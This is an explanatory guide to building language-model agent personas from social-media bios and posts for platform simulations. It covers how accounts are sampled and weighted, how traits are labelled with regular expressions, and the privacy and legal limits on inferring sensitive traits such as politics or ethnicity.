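# Building language-model personas from social-media bios and posts

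## What a persona built from a social-media account contains

Researchers can use a simulated platform to study how a rumour travels or what a change to a news feed would do. Each simulated user is an *agent*, a language model that the simulator repeatedly prompts to act in a situation, such as reading a page of posts. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. One model usually plays all the users. The agents differ because each receives its own feed, its own memory of earlier rounds and its own *persona*, the text that specifies whom the agent should act as.

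Later work follows the pattern of two early simulators, HiSim and OASIS. Mou, Wei and Huang (2024) presented HiSim in *Unveiling the Truth and Facilitating Change*. It forecasts how opinion shifts during social movements such as #MeToo. Each test event includes 1,000 real users. Language models play 300 active or influential ones, and simple formulas update the opinions of the rest. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *OASIS*, a general simulator of X and Reddit that can hold up to a million agents. They used it to replay the spread of 198 real posts and to study how opinions harden within a group and how readers copy earlier votes.

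Feed design is the other common use. In *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), agents read and discussed news under three ranking algorithms, and the one that promoted posts liked by political opponents produced the most constructive conversation across party lines. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, ran 13,835 agents on OASIS for 20 rounds. Moving two added news posts to the top of a 40-post feed raised engagement with news from about 0.03 actions per agent per round to 1.6, while adding four at random positions raised it to only 0.36. The team compared the effect of adding posts with a study of human users and found that both pointed in the same direction, but they made no such comparison for the much larger effect of reordering.

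The first feed experiment built its personas from answers to an American election survey, and the second drew age, gender and education from population statistics, so neither copied real accounts. A survey puts the same questions to everyone, so it captures the politics of people who would never post about them, and its sample can represent a country. But Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, point out that surveys record where respondents stand and not necessarily how much they care, so a persona can present a casual answer as a strong conviction. Census tables cover more people but hold less about each one. They mostly give separate totals for each trait, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, warn that combining such totals can produce a persona who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford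 health insurance. A social-media account shows what one person chose to talk about, how often and in what words, and it supplies real posts to test the agent against. But it leaves out a lot about its owner, who was not recruited as part of a sample. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *PsyMemBehav*, gathered 5.57 million actions by 5,862 real users and say that their collection favours accounts with rich histories and may under-represent quiet, private and new ones.

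### How the persona reaches the agent

The simulator includes the persona in the prompt every time the agent's turn comes, because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Mou and colleagues print a complete prompt from their #MeToo simulation. It begins with a statement that the model is using Twitter, followed by seven numbered items. The first is the persona, which opens with "You are" and a masked username and describes a highly active, influential activist with ties to progressive causes. The other six are the simulated date, a news report (guests at the Golden Globes wore black in solidarity with #MeToo), a summary of the user's past opinions, recent memories, the posts now on the user's page, and notifications. The prompt ends with the permitted actions (post, retweet, reply, like or do nothing) and an instruction to give a short thought followed by one action.

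The model retweeted a message praising the guests, giving as its reason that the message fitted "my progressive values and interests". The word "progressive" came from the persona, since no post on the page had described the user that way. The OASIS prompt places the persona under the heading "self-description" and explicitly instructs the agent to act consistently with it. A line in a persona is therefore closer to an instruction than to background information, so an incorrect line gives the agent a wrong instruction at every turn.

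Some designs leave out the written description and show the model a user's past posts, from which it must infer what the person is like. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) calls the description explicit and the raw history implicit. Zhang and colleagues combine a written profile with the five earlier actions that best match the thread the agent is reading.

An agent's persona is separate from its *public bio*, the short self-description that a platform displays beside a user's name. Other agents see the bio but not the persona. Michailidis and colleagues gave each of 500 agents both texts. The simulator showed a user's bio, at most 140 characters long, only when an agent had reposted that user and was deciding whether to follow them. The team then deleted partisan statements: party, past vote, and lists of loved and hated people and groups. Deleting them from the bios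 alone left the network almost as divided as before. Deleting them from the personas too moved it from near-complete segregation towards the rates of cross-party following found in real Twitter networks. Because agents saw bios only when deciding whether to follow someone, the result is weaker evidence about platforms that show them everywhere.

Michailidis and colleagues had a model write each bio from a persona, whereas with real accounts the researcher derives the persona from a bio the user has already written. The simulation can display that bio word for word, with no guesses added, but guesses about the user can still reach other parts of the simulation. The simulator in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) shows demographic cues beside each post, so every reader of the post sees any cue that was guessed. In OASIS, the recommendation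 system also uses the model-written user description to match posts to users, so an error in the description changes which posts the agent sees as well as how it reacts to them.

### One account, sorted by origin

A persona is built from an *account record*, which consists of one account's name, bio, dated posts, and follower and following counts. For example, an invented user, Sam Ortiz, has the bio "ICU nurse. Mum of a 6 year old. Leeds United till I die. Views mine." She has 240 followers and wrote 38 posts in 30 days. One post, dated 3 May 2024, says "41 today". She never states her politics, ethnicity or home town.

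A model asked to turn this record into a vivid persona might return the following.

> You are Sam Ortiz, a 41-year-old intensive-care nurse, mother of a six-year-old and devoted Leeds United fan. You are Hispanic, live in Leeds and vote Labour. You post about once a day to a small following. After night shifts you unwind by watching recordings of old matches, and you worry about how tired your colleagues look.

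It reads smoothly, and each of its four sentences has a different origin.

| Origin | What it rests on | In Sam's persona | How a researcher can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | The user's own words | Nurse, mother, Leeds United fan, aged 41 | Find the words and their date |
| Counted | Totals in the account record | About one post a day, small following | Count again |
| Inferred | A model's guess from indirect evidence | Labour voter, Hispanic, lives in Leeds | Measure the error rate on users whose answer is known |
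| Invented | Nothing in the record | Match recordings, worry about colleagues | No check is possible |

*Stated attributes*, traits the user declares explicitly, are the safest content, but they need a date. Sam was 41 in May 2024 and is older in any simulation set later. The #MeToo prompt described above seems to contain a dating error. Its simulated date is 7 January 2018, but the persona describes a bio that supports Joe Biden and Kamala Harris, who ran together in 2020. The bio was probably written well after the simulated events. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by building each profile only from actions that precede the ones they want to predict.

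Sam's follower count of 240 is a fact about the account on the day of collection, but whether her following is "small" depends on a cut-off somebody chose. HiSim, for instance, sorts its users into three levels of activity and influence. Simulators can also use counts outside the persona. OASIS feeds each user's hourly activity to its scheduler, the part of a simulator that decides when each agent acts.

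*Inferred attributes* are traits that a model guesses from indirect evidence, and current designs use many of them. HiSim has a model fill in gender, political leaning and account type when the bio does not make them clear. OASIS prompts a model for "inferred personality traits", and *PolicySim* (2026), a simulator for testing platform policies, prompts for the user's "likely identity". Zhang and colleagues use the most, with 41 descriptors per user, ranging from standard personality traits to moral values, anxiety and susceptibility to misinformation. They state that these are not validated psychological measurements. Whether a trait has to be inferred depends on the account. Sam announced her age, but a model may have to guess another user's age from vocabulary.

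A persona can contain details that the account supports only weakly or not at all. Supporting Leeds United is weak evidence of living in Leeds, since football clubs have fans everywhere, and nothing in Sam's record bears on how she spends the hours after a night shift. Unsupported detail tends to enter at the last step, when a model turns a list of attributes into prose, as HiSim's does. The template in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026), made for testing changes to an online service, keeps inferred demographics, behavioural statistics and model-written narrative in separate fields, but the agent receives them all in one prompt, with no indication that any field is less reliable than another.

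### Why the origin matters for trust

In a 2025 study, Li and colleagues found that the more of a persona a language model had written, the further simulated elections drifted from the real results. They began with personas containing only age, sex, race and state, taken directly from census data. A model then added traits from fixed lists, such as income and occupation, then open-ended traits, such as political affiliation and leisure, and finally wrote a free description. They used six open models to produce about a million personas, and had models vote and answer opinion questions in character. In one simulation of the 2024 US presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the personas with free descriptions gave every state to the Democrats. The census-only personas came closest to the actual vote.

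The tone of the model-written personas partly explains the drift. They were cheerful, full of words like "love", "proud" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. The models also supplied political affiliation, which may have caused some of the drift more directly. These personas came from census rows and answered multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect may be different for agents that imitate accounts and write posts. One model in the study, Yi-34B, leaned right where most leaned left, which suggests that the direction depends on the model. The mechanism should still carry over. Sam's record doesn't mention politics, so a model told to add a political affiliation has little to go on except its own assumptions about how nurses vote.

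Inferred scores still carry some information about behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues removed the 22 personality and value scores from the profiles given to a smaller model, its accuracy at picking which post or comment a user would respond to fell from 46.6 to 43.8 per cent. Removing the 19 scores for online habits cut it to 42.3. But a score can help predict replies without being true of the person, because the model may have summarised someone's posting habits and labelled the summary a personality trait. That is acceptable if a researcher only wants realistic replies, but not if they want to report how anxious people or Labour voters respond to a new feed, because the result would then be about people the model guessed were anxious or voted Labour.

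Stated, inferred and unknown attributes have to be separated before anyone writes the persona, because the finished prose doesn't show which is which. The researcher first chooses the accounts and decides how to protect their owners. The next steps are to record the stated attributes, decide which missing ones a model may infer and which stay unknown, and convert counts into classes such as low, medium and high. The profile text is written only after these steps, then checked for stereotypes and exaggeration and tested against real posts kept out of the persona.

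## Choosing the accounts and handling their owners' data

The accounts a researcher can collect don't represent any country's population, or even the platform's users. They leave out people who never joined, as well as quiet and private users. Collection tools also miss some public posts. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment of that site's data interface, found that the interface does not return all public content, and that the number of posts it returned for one search term changed with the sort order. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, studied three popular advice forums and found that users delete roughly half of their submissions, most of them within the first week. A researcher who collects those forums a month later will therefore miss many of the posts.

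Researchers then drop accounts with few posts, because two posts give a model little information about a person. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, started from 88.1 million tweets, 47.2 million Reddit submissions and 681,000 blog posts. They removed tweets under 300 characters, and kept a Reddit submission only if it had at least 300 characters, two comments and a score of two. A model then selected harmless posts that reflected personal experience, emotions or social behaviour. Fewer than one tweet in a hundred remained. Finally, the team discarded every user with fewer than six remaining posts.

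Posts that meet a 300-character minimum are unusual on X, where the ordinary limit is 280 characters. Sam Ortiz could fail this test even though she wrote 38 posts in a month. The only evidence of her age is the post "41 today", which is eight characters long.

Such filters make it easier to write a rich persona, but they also change who is in the simulated population. Every agent comes from someone who writes often and at length, so a simulation of a rumour includes few of the people who would have scrolled past it. HiSim uses formulas to represent less active users, but even they had posted about the event. Because harmful posts are removed, a simulation of harassment built from this pool would also have too few harassers.

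### Bots, advertisers and the cut-off date

A minimum number of posts does not exclude accounts that post advertisements all day. For *SocioVerse*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about a million users of X and nine million of RedNote, a Chinese platform, and checked how often each account posted and how much its posts resembled one another. They give a cut-off only for resemblance, removing accounts with a word-repetition ratio above 0.3 as likely bots or advertisers.

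Repetition does not reliably distinguish bots from people. A nurse may write "Night shift done" every morning, and a bot may use a language model to reword each advertisement. X requires automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label and name their operator in the bio, so researchers can identify the bots that comply by checking for these before computing anything.

The last filter is by date. To simulate a news event, the persona must be built only from posts written before the event, or the agent will read its user's real reaction and repeat it. SocioVerse's study of the release of ChatGPT took RedNote users interested in technology as the potential audience and restricted the agents' context to the period before the news. It then compared these agents' questionnaire answers with those of agents built from users who actually discussed ChatGPT. The bio and follower count should also come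 from before the event.

A cut-off date for posts does not remove what the language model learned in training. Most current models were trained on text about ChatGPT, even if the persona leaves it out. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the successor to SocioVerse, therefore reports some of its economic forecasts separately for the months after the model's training data ends.

### Matching the pool to a population

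The accounts that remain will have the wrong mix of ages, genders and other attributes. A researcher can correct for this by labeling the accounts for these attributes and weighting some more than others. SocioVerse had models label some users, people check those labels, and small classifiers label the rest.

The usual method is *iterative proportional fitting*. It adjusts the cells of a table, step by step, until the row and column totals match known targets. In each round the researcher first goes through the rows and then through the columns, changing every cell by the same rule:

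new cell = old cell × target total ÷ current total

Suppose a sample of ten accounts, including Sam's, has the following make-up, and a census gives the target totals, scaled to ten people.

| | Women | Men | Current total | Target total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 40 and over | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Current total | 3 | 7 | 10 | |
| Target total | 5 | 5 | | 10 |

Round one corrects age first. The under-40 row has six accounts and should have four, so both of its cells are multiplied by 4/6. The cells in the older row are multiplied by 6/4. The age totals are now right, but the women add up to 2.83 and the men to 7.17, and each should be 5. Multiplying the women's column by 5/2.83 and the men's by 5/7.17 corrects gender but shifts the age totals slightly, to 4.21 and 5.79. Round two repeats both corrections.

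| Group | Start | Round 1, age | Round 1, gender | Round 2, age | Round 2, gender | Weight per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 2 | 1.33 | 2.35 | 2.23 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Men under 40 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.76 | 0.44 |
| Women 40 and over | 1 | 1.50 | 2.65 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| Men 40 and over | 3 | 4.50 | 3.14 | 3.26 | 3.24 | 1.08 |

After two rounds, every total lies within 0.01 of its target. The researcher can then draw agents in proportion to the weights. Sam is the only woman over 40 in the sample, so a simulation with 1,000 agents would contain about 276 copies of her. More than a quarter of the simulated population would love Leeds United and share any mistake in her persona.

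SocioVerse used the method to simulate a US presidential election with about 330,000 agents, fitting gender, race, age group, ideology and party for each state. Most of the runs did not converge, which can happen when cells are empty or when targets from different sources disagree, but 888 of the 918 fitted totals came within 5 per cent of their targets. In the battleground states, agents with random demographics typically missed the real vote shares by 37 percentage points when Qwen2.5-72B simulated them. With matched demographics, the error fell to 3.3 points. Much of that gain probably comes from matching party and ideology, because the share of Republicans in a population largely determines its election result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that matching on age and gender alone would help much.

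### Matching on personality

Hu and colleagues matched their pool of personas to people's questionnaire answers instead of demographic totals. The answers came from a million people in 223 countries and regions who took a test of the Big Five, a standard set of five broad personality dimensions. Hu and colleagues had a language model take the same test in the character of each persona. They then represented every persona and human respondent as a point in the same space, with similar answers close together.

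The alignment has two stages. In the first, the team estimated the density of humans and of personas around each persona's point and divided the human density by the persona density. A high ratio means the pool has too few personas of that kind, so the team kept the 70 per cent of personas with the highest ratios. In the second, they used optimal transport, a method that pairs two sets of points, to match personas with humans so that the total squared difference between their answers was as small as possible. They then drew 5,000 personas, favouring those with a smaller average squared difference from the humans paired with them.

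Hu and colleagues report that their aligned personas cut the mismatch with human answers by 38 to 50 per cent, depending on the model, compared with the best persona set from elsewhere. Those figures combine the benefit of alignment with the benefit of starting from real posts. A comparison with 5,000 random personas from their own pool isolates the effect of alignment. The reduction then averages 29 per cent over three models, ranging from about 40 per cent with Qwen2.5-72B to about 10 per cent with Phi-4. On three other psychological questionnaires, not used for alignment, the reduction is only 5 per cent, and most of the aligned personas' advantage came from the pool.

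The procedure also aligns the answers a model gives in character, not the account owners' personalities. A model that tends to play people as too agreeable can still produce the right overall distribution if the team selects enough personas that it happens to play as disagreeable, even if the owners of those accounts are not. A researcher who changes the model should therefore repeat the alignment.

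### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting can't make up for an empty cell, a demographic group with no accounts in the sample. Without Sam, the ten-account sample would have no women over 40, and no number of rounds of weighting would add one. SocioVerse2's population service can either fill an empty cell with artificial respondents, labelled as such, or leave the cell out and report the gap. Hu and colleagues fill gaps by rewriting the nearest personas they have. To obtain American teenagers, for example, their system turned a health-conscious young adult in Penticton, Canada, into a 16-year-old Californian on her school's track team. The rewritten persona no longer has a real user behind it, so nobody can test it against that user's posts.

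A sample can also miss certain kinds of people within the groups it contains, which is harder to notice. Weighting can raise the share of women over 40, but only by copying the ones who post. If women over 40 who only read differ from them in politics or temper, the simulation will misrepresent the group even though the totals match. Matching totals can also hide wrong labels, because the weights are fitted to the labels assigned to accounts rather than to their owners' actual characteristics.

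Combinations of traits remain a problem. The targets in the worked example fix how many people are under 40 and how many are women, but not how many are both. Any number of young women from zero to four would meet them. Fitting gives 2.24 because it preserves the association between age and gender in the original sample, which here has ten accounts. With dozens of traits, totals for each trait leave almost all the combinations undetermined.

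SocioVerse2 combines five pools: 973,928 X users, 9,158,404 RedNote users, and three open collections of personas. One of those collections, MatrAIx Persona 1M, describes each persona on up to 1,290 dimensions, but its makers calibrated it only to the totals for each dimension separately. It could therefore have the right shares of pensioners and students but far too many people who are both. Its makers state that it represents no real population. SocioVerse2 uses it only to supplement other pools and never treats its texts as real behavioural data.

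Matching full sets of answers, as Hu and colleagues do, should preserve combinations of answers better than matching single totals, but the improvement they found was small. The average difference between trait correlations in the simulated population and those in human data fell from 0.380 with random personas to 0.365 with aligned ones, which is still large because correlations range only from −1 to 1.

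### What platforms and the law allow

Matching accounts on an attribute means labelling each person's account with it. X's *Restricted use cases*, as it stood in April 2026, prohibits developers from deriving or inferring a user's political affiliation, religion, health, racial or ethnic origin, sexual orientation, trade union membership, money troubles or involvement in crime. It also prohibits storing such inferences. Age, gender and occupation are not on the list, but a separate clause prohibits "individual profiling or psychographic segmentation", which could describe a set of inferred personality scores.

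X makes an exception for aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, such as usernames or user IDs. A researcher may be able to count how many posts about a strike sound angry, but not keep a file that marks a particular user as a Labour voter. X's shorter summary for developers is stricter than the detailed page on two points. It prohibits storing any information in the sensitive categories, which on a literal reading includes political views that a user has stated in a bio. It also prohibits training machine-learning models on X data, whereas the detailed page mentions only "a foundation or frontier model". The broader wording would cover a small classifier that guesses age.

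SocioVerse collected user IDs with posts from X, and its labels include party, ideology, race and religion. SocioVerse2 reuses this pool and states that all its pools comply with the source platforms' terms. Unless X gave separate permission, the pool does not appear to comply with X's current terms, because the exception for aggregate analysis does not cover labels on individual users.

Reddit's terms are a separate contract, so permission from X doesn't cover Reddit data. According to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024), Reddit forbids companies that license its data from using deleted posts or comments. A researcher needs to check Reddit's developer terms for each kind of label before collecting any data.

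European law applies even when the platform permits the data's use. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, prohibits processing personal data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or union membership, as well as data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Lawyers call these *special categories*. The article has exceptions, including explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", and research authorised by a law that provides safeguards.

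The same prohibition covers inferred traits. In a 2022 case, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether publishing the name of an official's partner online disclosed sensitive data. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could work out the official's sexual orientation from it. The court held that the prohibition covers any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information", as Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* reports. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* adds that the court's reading of "reveal" includes deduction and cross-referencing. Guessing "votes Labour" from Sam's job and posts is such a deduction. So is describing a user as "likely Asian, possibly Chinese", as a persona printed by Hu and colleagues does. That persona also calls its user openly gay.

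For politics, religion, health and ethnicity, the rules come to this:

| What the researcher does | X's developer rules | GDPR, Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a trait that the user states | Not an inference, but X's summary also prohibits storing it | Special category; the exception for data made public may apply |
| Has a model infer the trait for an account | Prohibited | Special category; needs an exception such as explicit consent or authorised research |
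| Keeps only group totals, with no identifiers | Permitted if the law and the other terms allow it | The totals may fall outside the law if they identify nobody, but the labelling that produced them does not |

The European rules may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but removed a planned change to the special categories of sensitive data before publication, according to Newman's *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (2025). *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights group EDRi, found that a compromise text among member states also appeared to drop proposed changes to the definitions of personal data and scientific research. The amendments were still under negotiation in mid-2026, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026).

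### Whether a reader can trace a persona to its source

A persona may be unsafe to publish even with permission to build it. The most common safeguard is to replace the username, but this does little to protect the user's identity if the persona repeats their words. Searching the web for "Mum of a 6 year old. Leeds United till I die" may bring up Sam's profile immediately.

Rewording a quoted post often fails to hide its source. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle took 22 research reports that had disguised their Reddit sources and tried to find the original posts with three search services. He found sources for all three reports that quoted posts word for word and for 11 of the 19 that reworded them. The sample is small and contains no personas, but a persona presents the same problem in a shorter text. The methods that make personas accurate can make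 the problem worse. Hu and colleagues, for example, instruct their model to cite evidence from the user's posts so that it invents less.

Facts can identify a person even when none of her posts are quoted. "41 today", posted on 3 May 2024, gives Sam's date of birth as 3 May 1983. Together with her occupation, her child's age and her football club, that date may point to only one person. "In her early forties" would work equally well in the simulation, and the table of ages and genders needs only "40 and over". SocioVerse2's population service withholds raw posts and supplies only demographic tags and statistical profiles, yet SocioVerse2 still warns that rich combinations of traits could identify people. Reagle's conclusion that disguise works only if the researcher tests it also applies to personas. The test is to search for the persona's phrases and facts before releasing the persona.

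Another common safeguard is to publish post IDs instead of the posts. Other researchers use the IDs to fetch the current text from the platform, so they can't retrieve posts that their writers have deleted. But the dataset shrinks as posts disappear, and if half of them go, as in the forums that Reagle studied, nobody can rebuild the same personas. While a post is still up, its ID also leads to the account, so a file that pairs IDs with inferred politics exposes the account owners the researcher meant to protect. X's pages conflict on how freely academics may share IDs. *Restricted use cases* allows unlimited sharing for non-commercial research, whereas X's *Developer Policy* requires X's written approval unless the purpose is peer review or validation. Following the stricter page is safer.

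People can opt out only if they know they are in the dataset, and the owners of scraped accounts rarely do. Deleting a post is a clearer signal of what the owner wants. X requires anyone who stores its posts to delete or change them when the originals disappear or change, and to do so within 24 hours if X or the account owner asks. But a sentence based on a deleted post stays in the persona even after the post is removed from the database. To find such sentences, researchers can record which post supports each line of the persona, in a restricted file separate from the one the simulator reads. Without that record, they have to rewrite the whole persona after a deletion.

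Synthetic profiles offer the most protection, provided that they do not copy one person's unusual combination of facts. A researcher who needs politics in the simulation can use a survey to find how common each political affiliation is within each age group and gender, then randomly assign affiliations in those proportions to personas that no longer correspond to particular accounts. This avoids guessing how Sam votes, but the agent no longer represents her, so her real posts can't be used to check its behavior.

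## Reading stated attributes from bios with regular expressions

The simplest way to record stated attributes is to search each bio for the wording in which people usually state them. A *regular expression* is a short formula that describes a set of character strings. A program compares it with a text and returns whatever matches. The method costs almost nothing to run on a million bios, always gives the same answer, and preserves the exact words behind each label. Four short patterns, all ignoring capitals, could look for age, gender, occupation and party:

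```
age          (\d+) years? old
gender       \b(she/her|mum|wife)\b
occupation   \b(nurse|teacher|doctor)\b
party        \b(labour|tory) (voter|member)\b
```

In the age pattern, `\d` matches any digit and `+` means one or more of whatever comes just before it, so `\d+` matches both 6 and 41. The question mark makes the preceding character optional, so the pattern accepts both "year" and "years". The parentheses mark the part to return, here the number. In the other patterns, the vertical bar means "or", and the parentheses also enclose each list of alternatives. `\b` marks the edge of a word, which stops "mum" from matching inside "mumble". Every other character, including a space, matches itself.

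Sam Ortiz's bio reads "ICU nurse. Mum of a 6 year old. Leeds United till I die. Views mine." The occupation pattern correctly returns "nurse", and the party pattern correctly returns nothing. The age pattern wrongly returns 6, which is her child's age. The gender pattern matches "Mum", which the researcher's code turns into "woman". That goes slightly beyond what Sam wrote, so the code should store the word "Mum" beside the label. A pattern built from a list of town names would wrongly return "Leeds" from "Leeds United".

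A stricter age pattern requires words that normally introduce the writer's own age, followed by exactly two digits:

```
\b(I'm|I am|aged) (\d\d)\b
```

The pattern now correctly skips Sam's bio, but it also misses "41, nurse", "forty-one", "41 years old", "born in 1983" and any “I’m” typed with a curly apostrophe. It still wrongly returns 12 from "Dad to Joe, aged 12". Gender patterns involve the same trade-off. Those in *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026) accept "mother" or "wife" only after "I am" or "I'm". This excludes "my mother", but it would also exclude Sam, whose bio, like many short ones, leaves out "I am".

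Researchers recover some of the missed statements by adding patterns and setting the order in which they run. Sloan, Morgan and colleagues (2015), in *Who Tweets?*, searched for a year of birth before "years old". One of their examples is a "24 year old accountant born in 1989" who has turned 25 without updating her profile. The only date attached to a bio is the day it was collected, so any age in it may be out of date. Sam's "41 today" needs its own pattern, `\b(\d\d) today\b`, which would also match "28 today and no fan in the office". If the match is right, the post's date gives the birth year, and storing that instead of the age keeps the label correct whenever the simulation is set.

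### How patterns fail

A pattern matches characters, whatever they mean in context. The errors fall into a few types, shown here with invented bios.

| Failure | Example bio | Wrong result | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's attribute | "Proud son of a nurse" | Nurse | Reject matches after "son of" or "mum of" |
| Negation | "Not a doctor, stop asking" | Doctor | Reject matches after "not a" |
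| Joke | "I'm 50% coffee" | Aged 50 | Reject percentages; most jokes need a human reader |
| Quotation | "'Trust me, I'm a doctor'" | Doctor | Ignore text inside quotation marks |
| Former status | "Ex-teacher, now a potter" | Teacher | Look for "ex-", "former" and "retired" |
| Mention of a politician | "Blocked by Boris Johnson" | Conservative | Require a statement such as "Tory voter" |
| Another language | "Infirmière et maman" | No label | Write patterns for each language |
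| Organisation account | "Nurse uniforms, free delivery" | Nurse | Separate organisations from people first |

Occupations are especially prone to such errors because many job titles have other uses. Sloan and colleagues searched British Twitter bios for the 28,019 entries in an official list of occupations and took the first match as the user's job. Three of the researchers checked 1,000 results. In the 241 cases that all three rejected, the most common words were "member", "head" and "supporter". "Smith" was usually a surname, "owner" often referred to a pet or a car, and "runner" was a hobby. The team also had to write a rule for "Doctor Who fan". If Sam had written "Leeds United supporter" before "ICU nurse", their method would have recorded her job as supporter.

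Each added rule also discards some correct matches. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, searched bios for words such as "black", "white", "Asian" and "Latina" and found 2.5 million users who matched exactly one ethnic group. Many of those bios did not describe their owners' ethnicity. The team scored each bio by how close the keyword was to words people often use for themselves, such as "farmer", and kept only those with high scores. Of these labels, 76.7 per cent were correct. Four filters raised the figure to 86.8 per cent by removing bios that also named other colours, keywords before a plural ("white people"), 286 set phrases such as "black sheep", and words in quotation marks. The scoring and filters together left only 228,000 users.

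Some filters were more useful than others. On its own, the list of set phrases raised the share of correct labels to 82.5 per cent, whereas the plural filter removed 212,000 users without changing the share. A researcher should therefore test each rule separately. The 86.8 per cent is probably optimistic, since the team measured it on the same hand-labelled bios they used to tune the score. On 192 other bios, the score correctly separated self-descriptions from other uses 72.4 per cent of the time. That is a different measure, but it suggests that the method does less well on new data.

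### Precision and coverage

Two numbers describe how well a pattern works:

precision = correct labels ÷ labels returned

coverage = accounts with a label ÷ all accounts

Suppose an age pattern matches 300 of 1,000 bios and gets 285 of them right. Its precision is 285/300, or 95 per cent, and its coverage is 300/1,000, or 30 per cent. The right entry for the other 700 users is "unknown", and some of them may have stated an age in a form the pattern missed. *Recall* is the share of all stated ages that the pattern reads correctly. If 380 of the 1,000 bios state an age, recall is 285/380, or 75 per cent.

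Researchers measure precision by checking a sample of matches by hand. After finishing the rules, they run them on bios not used in writing them and draw a random sample of the matches. Two people separately read each full bio in the sample, mark the label as right, wrong or unclear, and then settle their disagreements. If 190 of 200 labels are right, the true precision is probably between 91 and 97 per cent. Researchers can also read a sample of unmatched bios to see what the rules miss.

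People do not always agree on what a bio states. *A Method to Analyze Multiple Social Identities in Twitter Bios* (2021) used one regular expression to split bios into phrases, such as "ICU nurse" and "Mum of a 6 year old", and asked annotators which phrases expressed an identity. Their agreement was 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A precision of 99 per cent would be suspicious for a trait that annotators often disagree about.

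Overall precision can be high even when the pattern is often wrong for one group. Suppose 270 of the 300 age labels are under 40 and 267 of those are right, but only 18 of the 30 labels of 40 and over are right. Precision is 95 per cent overall, but 99 per cent for the younger group and 60 per cent for the older one. If the researcher weights the older accounts up to match a census, as in the ten-account sample, the mislabelled accounts in that group also count for more.

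Gayo-Avello (2010), in *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms*, collected 1.8 million Twitter accounts to compare ways of ranking users. To describe the users in an appendix, he searched their bios for a number followed by "years old" or "year-old", which gave an age for 10,915 of them (0.6 per cent). He then listed the words most typical of each age group. The words for users aged 15 to 24 plausibly included "school" and "college", but those for users supposedly under ten included "mom", "son", "daughter" and "married". These users were parents who had given their children's ages, as Sam does, so precision in the youngest group was close to zero.

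Gayo-Avello also assigned a gender to 36 per cent of the accounts by comparing users' names with American census lists, which makes gender an inferred attribute by the definitions used here. He had both age and gender for only 4,295 accounts, about one in 420. Coverage falls quickly when several traits are required at once, which matters because personas usually combine many.

### What later studies found

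Later work searched posts as well as bios, because people write far more posts. For *ReportAGE*, Klein, Magge and Gonzalez-Hernandez (2022) ran 26 broad patterns over Twitter posts and had annotators read 11,000 of the matches. Only 32 per cent gave the user's age. The rest included posts such as "watch me at 21", which could refer to the present or the future. The team therefore trained a classifier to find the posts that did give an age, then used 87 further patterns to work it out, so that "Two more years until my 21st" gives 19.

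*AskDoc* (2025) used regular expressions to look for age, gender and race in Reddit posts asking for medical advice. People who ask a doctor a question have a reason to give their age, and most give it in a compact form such as "22M".

| Study | Text searched | Trait | Coverage | Result of hand check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan and colleagues | British Twitter bios | Age | 0.37% of users | 1 error in 1,471 matches |
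| Sloan and colleagues | British Twitter bios | Occupation | 8% of users | 58–76% correct |
| Klein and colleagues | All posts by users who had announced a pregnancy | Age | 54% of users | 80.5% correct, tested on a wider set of posts |
| *AskDoc* | Medical posts on Reddit | Age | 92% of posts | 99.7% correct in a sample of 100 posts |

The range for occupation runs from the 58 per cent of labels that all three checkers accepted to the 76 per cent that at least one accepted. The single error in the age results came from a business "born in 1887", which the program recorded as a user aged 127. Klein and colleagues' precision of 80.5 per cent understates how useful their labels are for personas, because in 61 of the 141 errors the program misread a correctly stated age by one year. An error of one year seldom matters for a persona described as "in her early forties", and counting those 61 labels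 as correct would raise precision to about 89 per cent.

Coverage differs mostly because people write different things in each place. Few bios include an age, but someone who posts for years is likely to mention a birthday eventually. Researchers can't expect results like *AskDoc*'s from ordinary accounts.

Users state their party much less often than their age, even in posts. Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, searched five years of Reddit posts and comments. They found a birth year for about 400,000 users and a gender for about as many, but a party for only 6,118. Their party patterns required statements such as "I'm a democrat" and excluded negations, so they would not count people who merely argued about a politician. They also dropped the roughly 4 per cent of users whose statements contradicted one another. This check is easy to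 run, but it also removes anyone who changed party.

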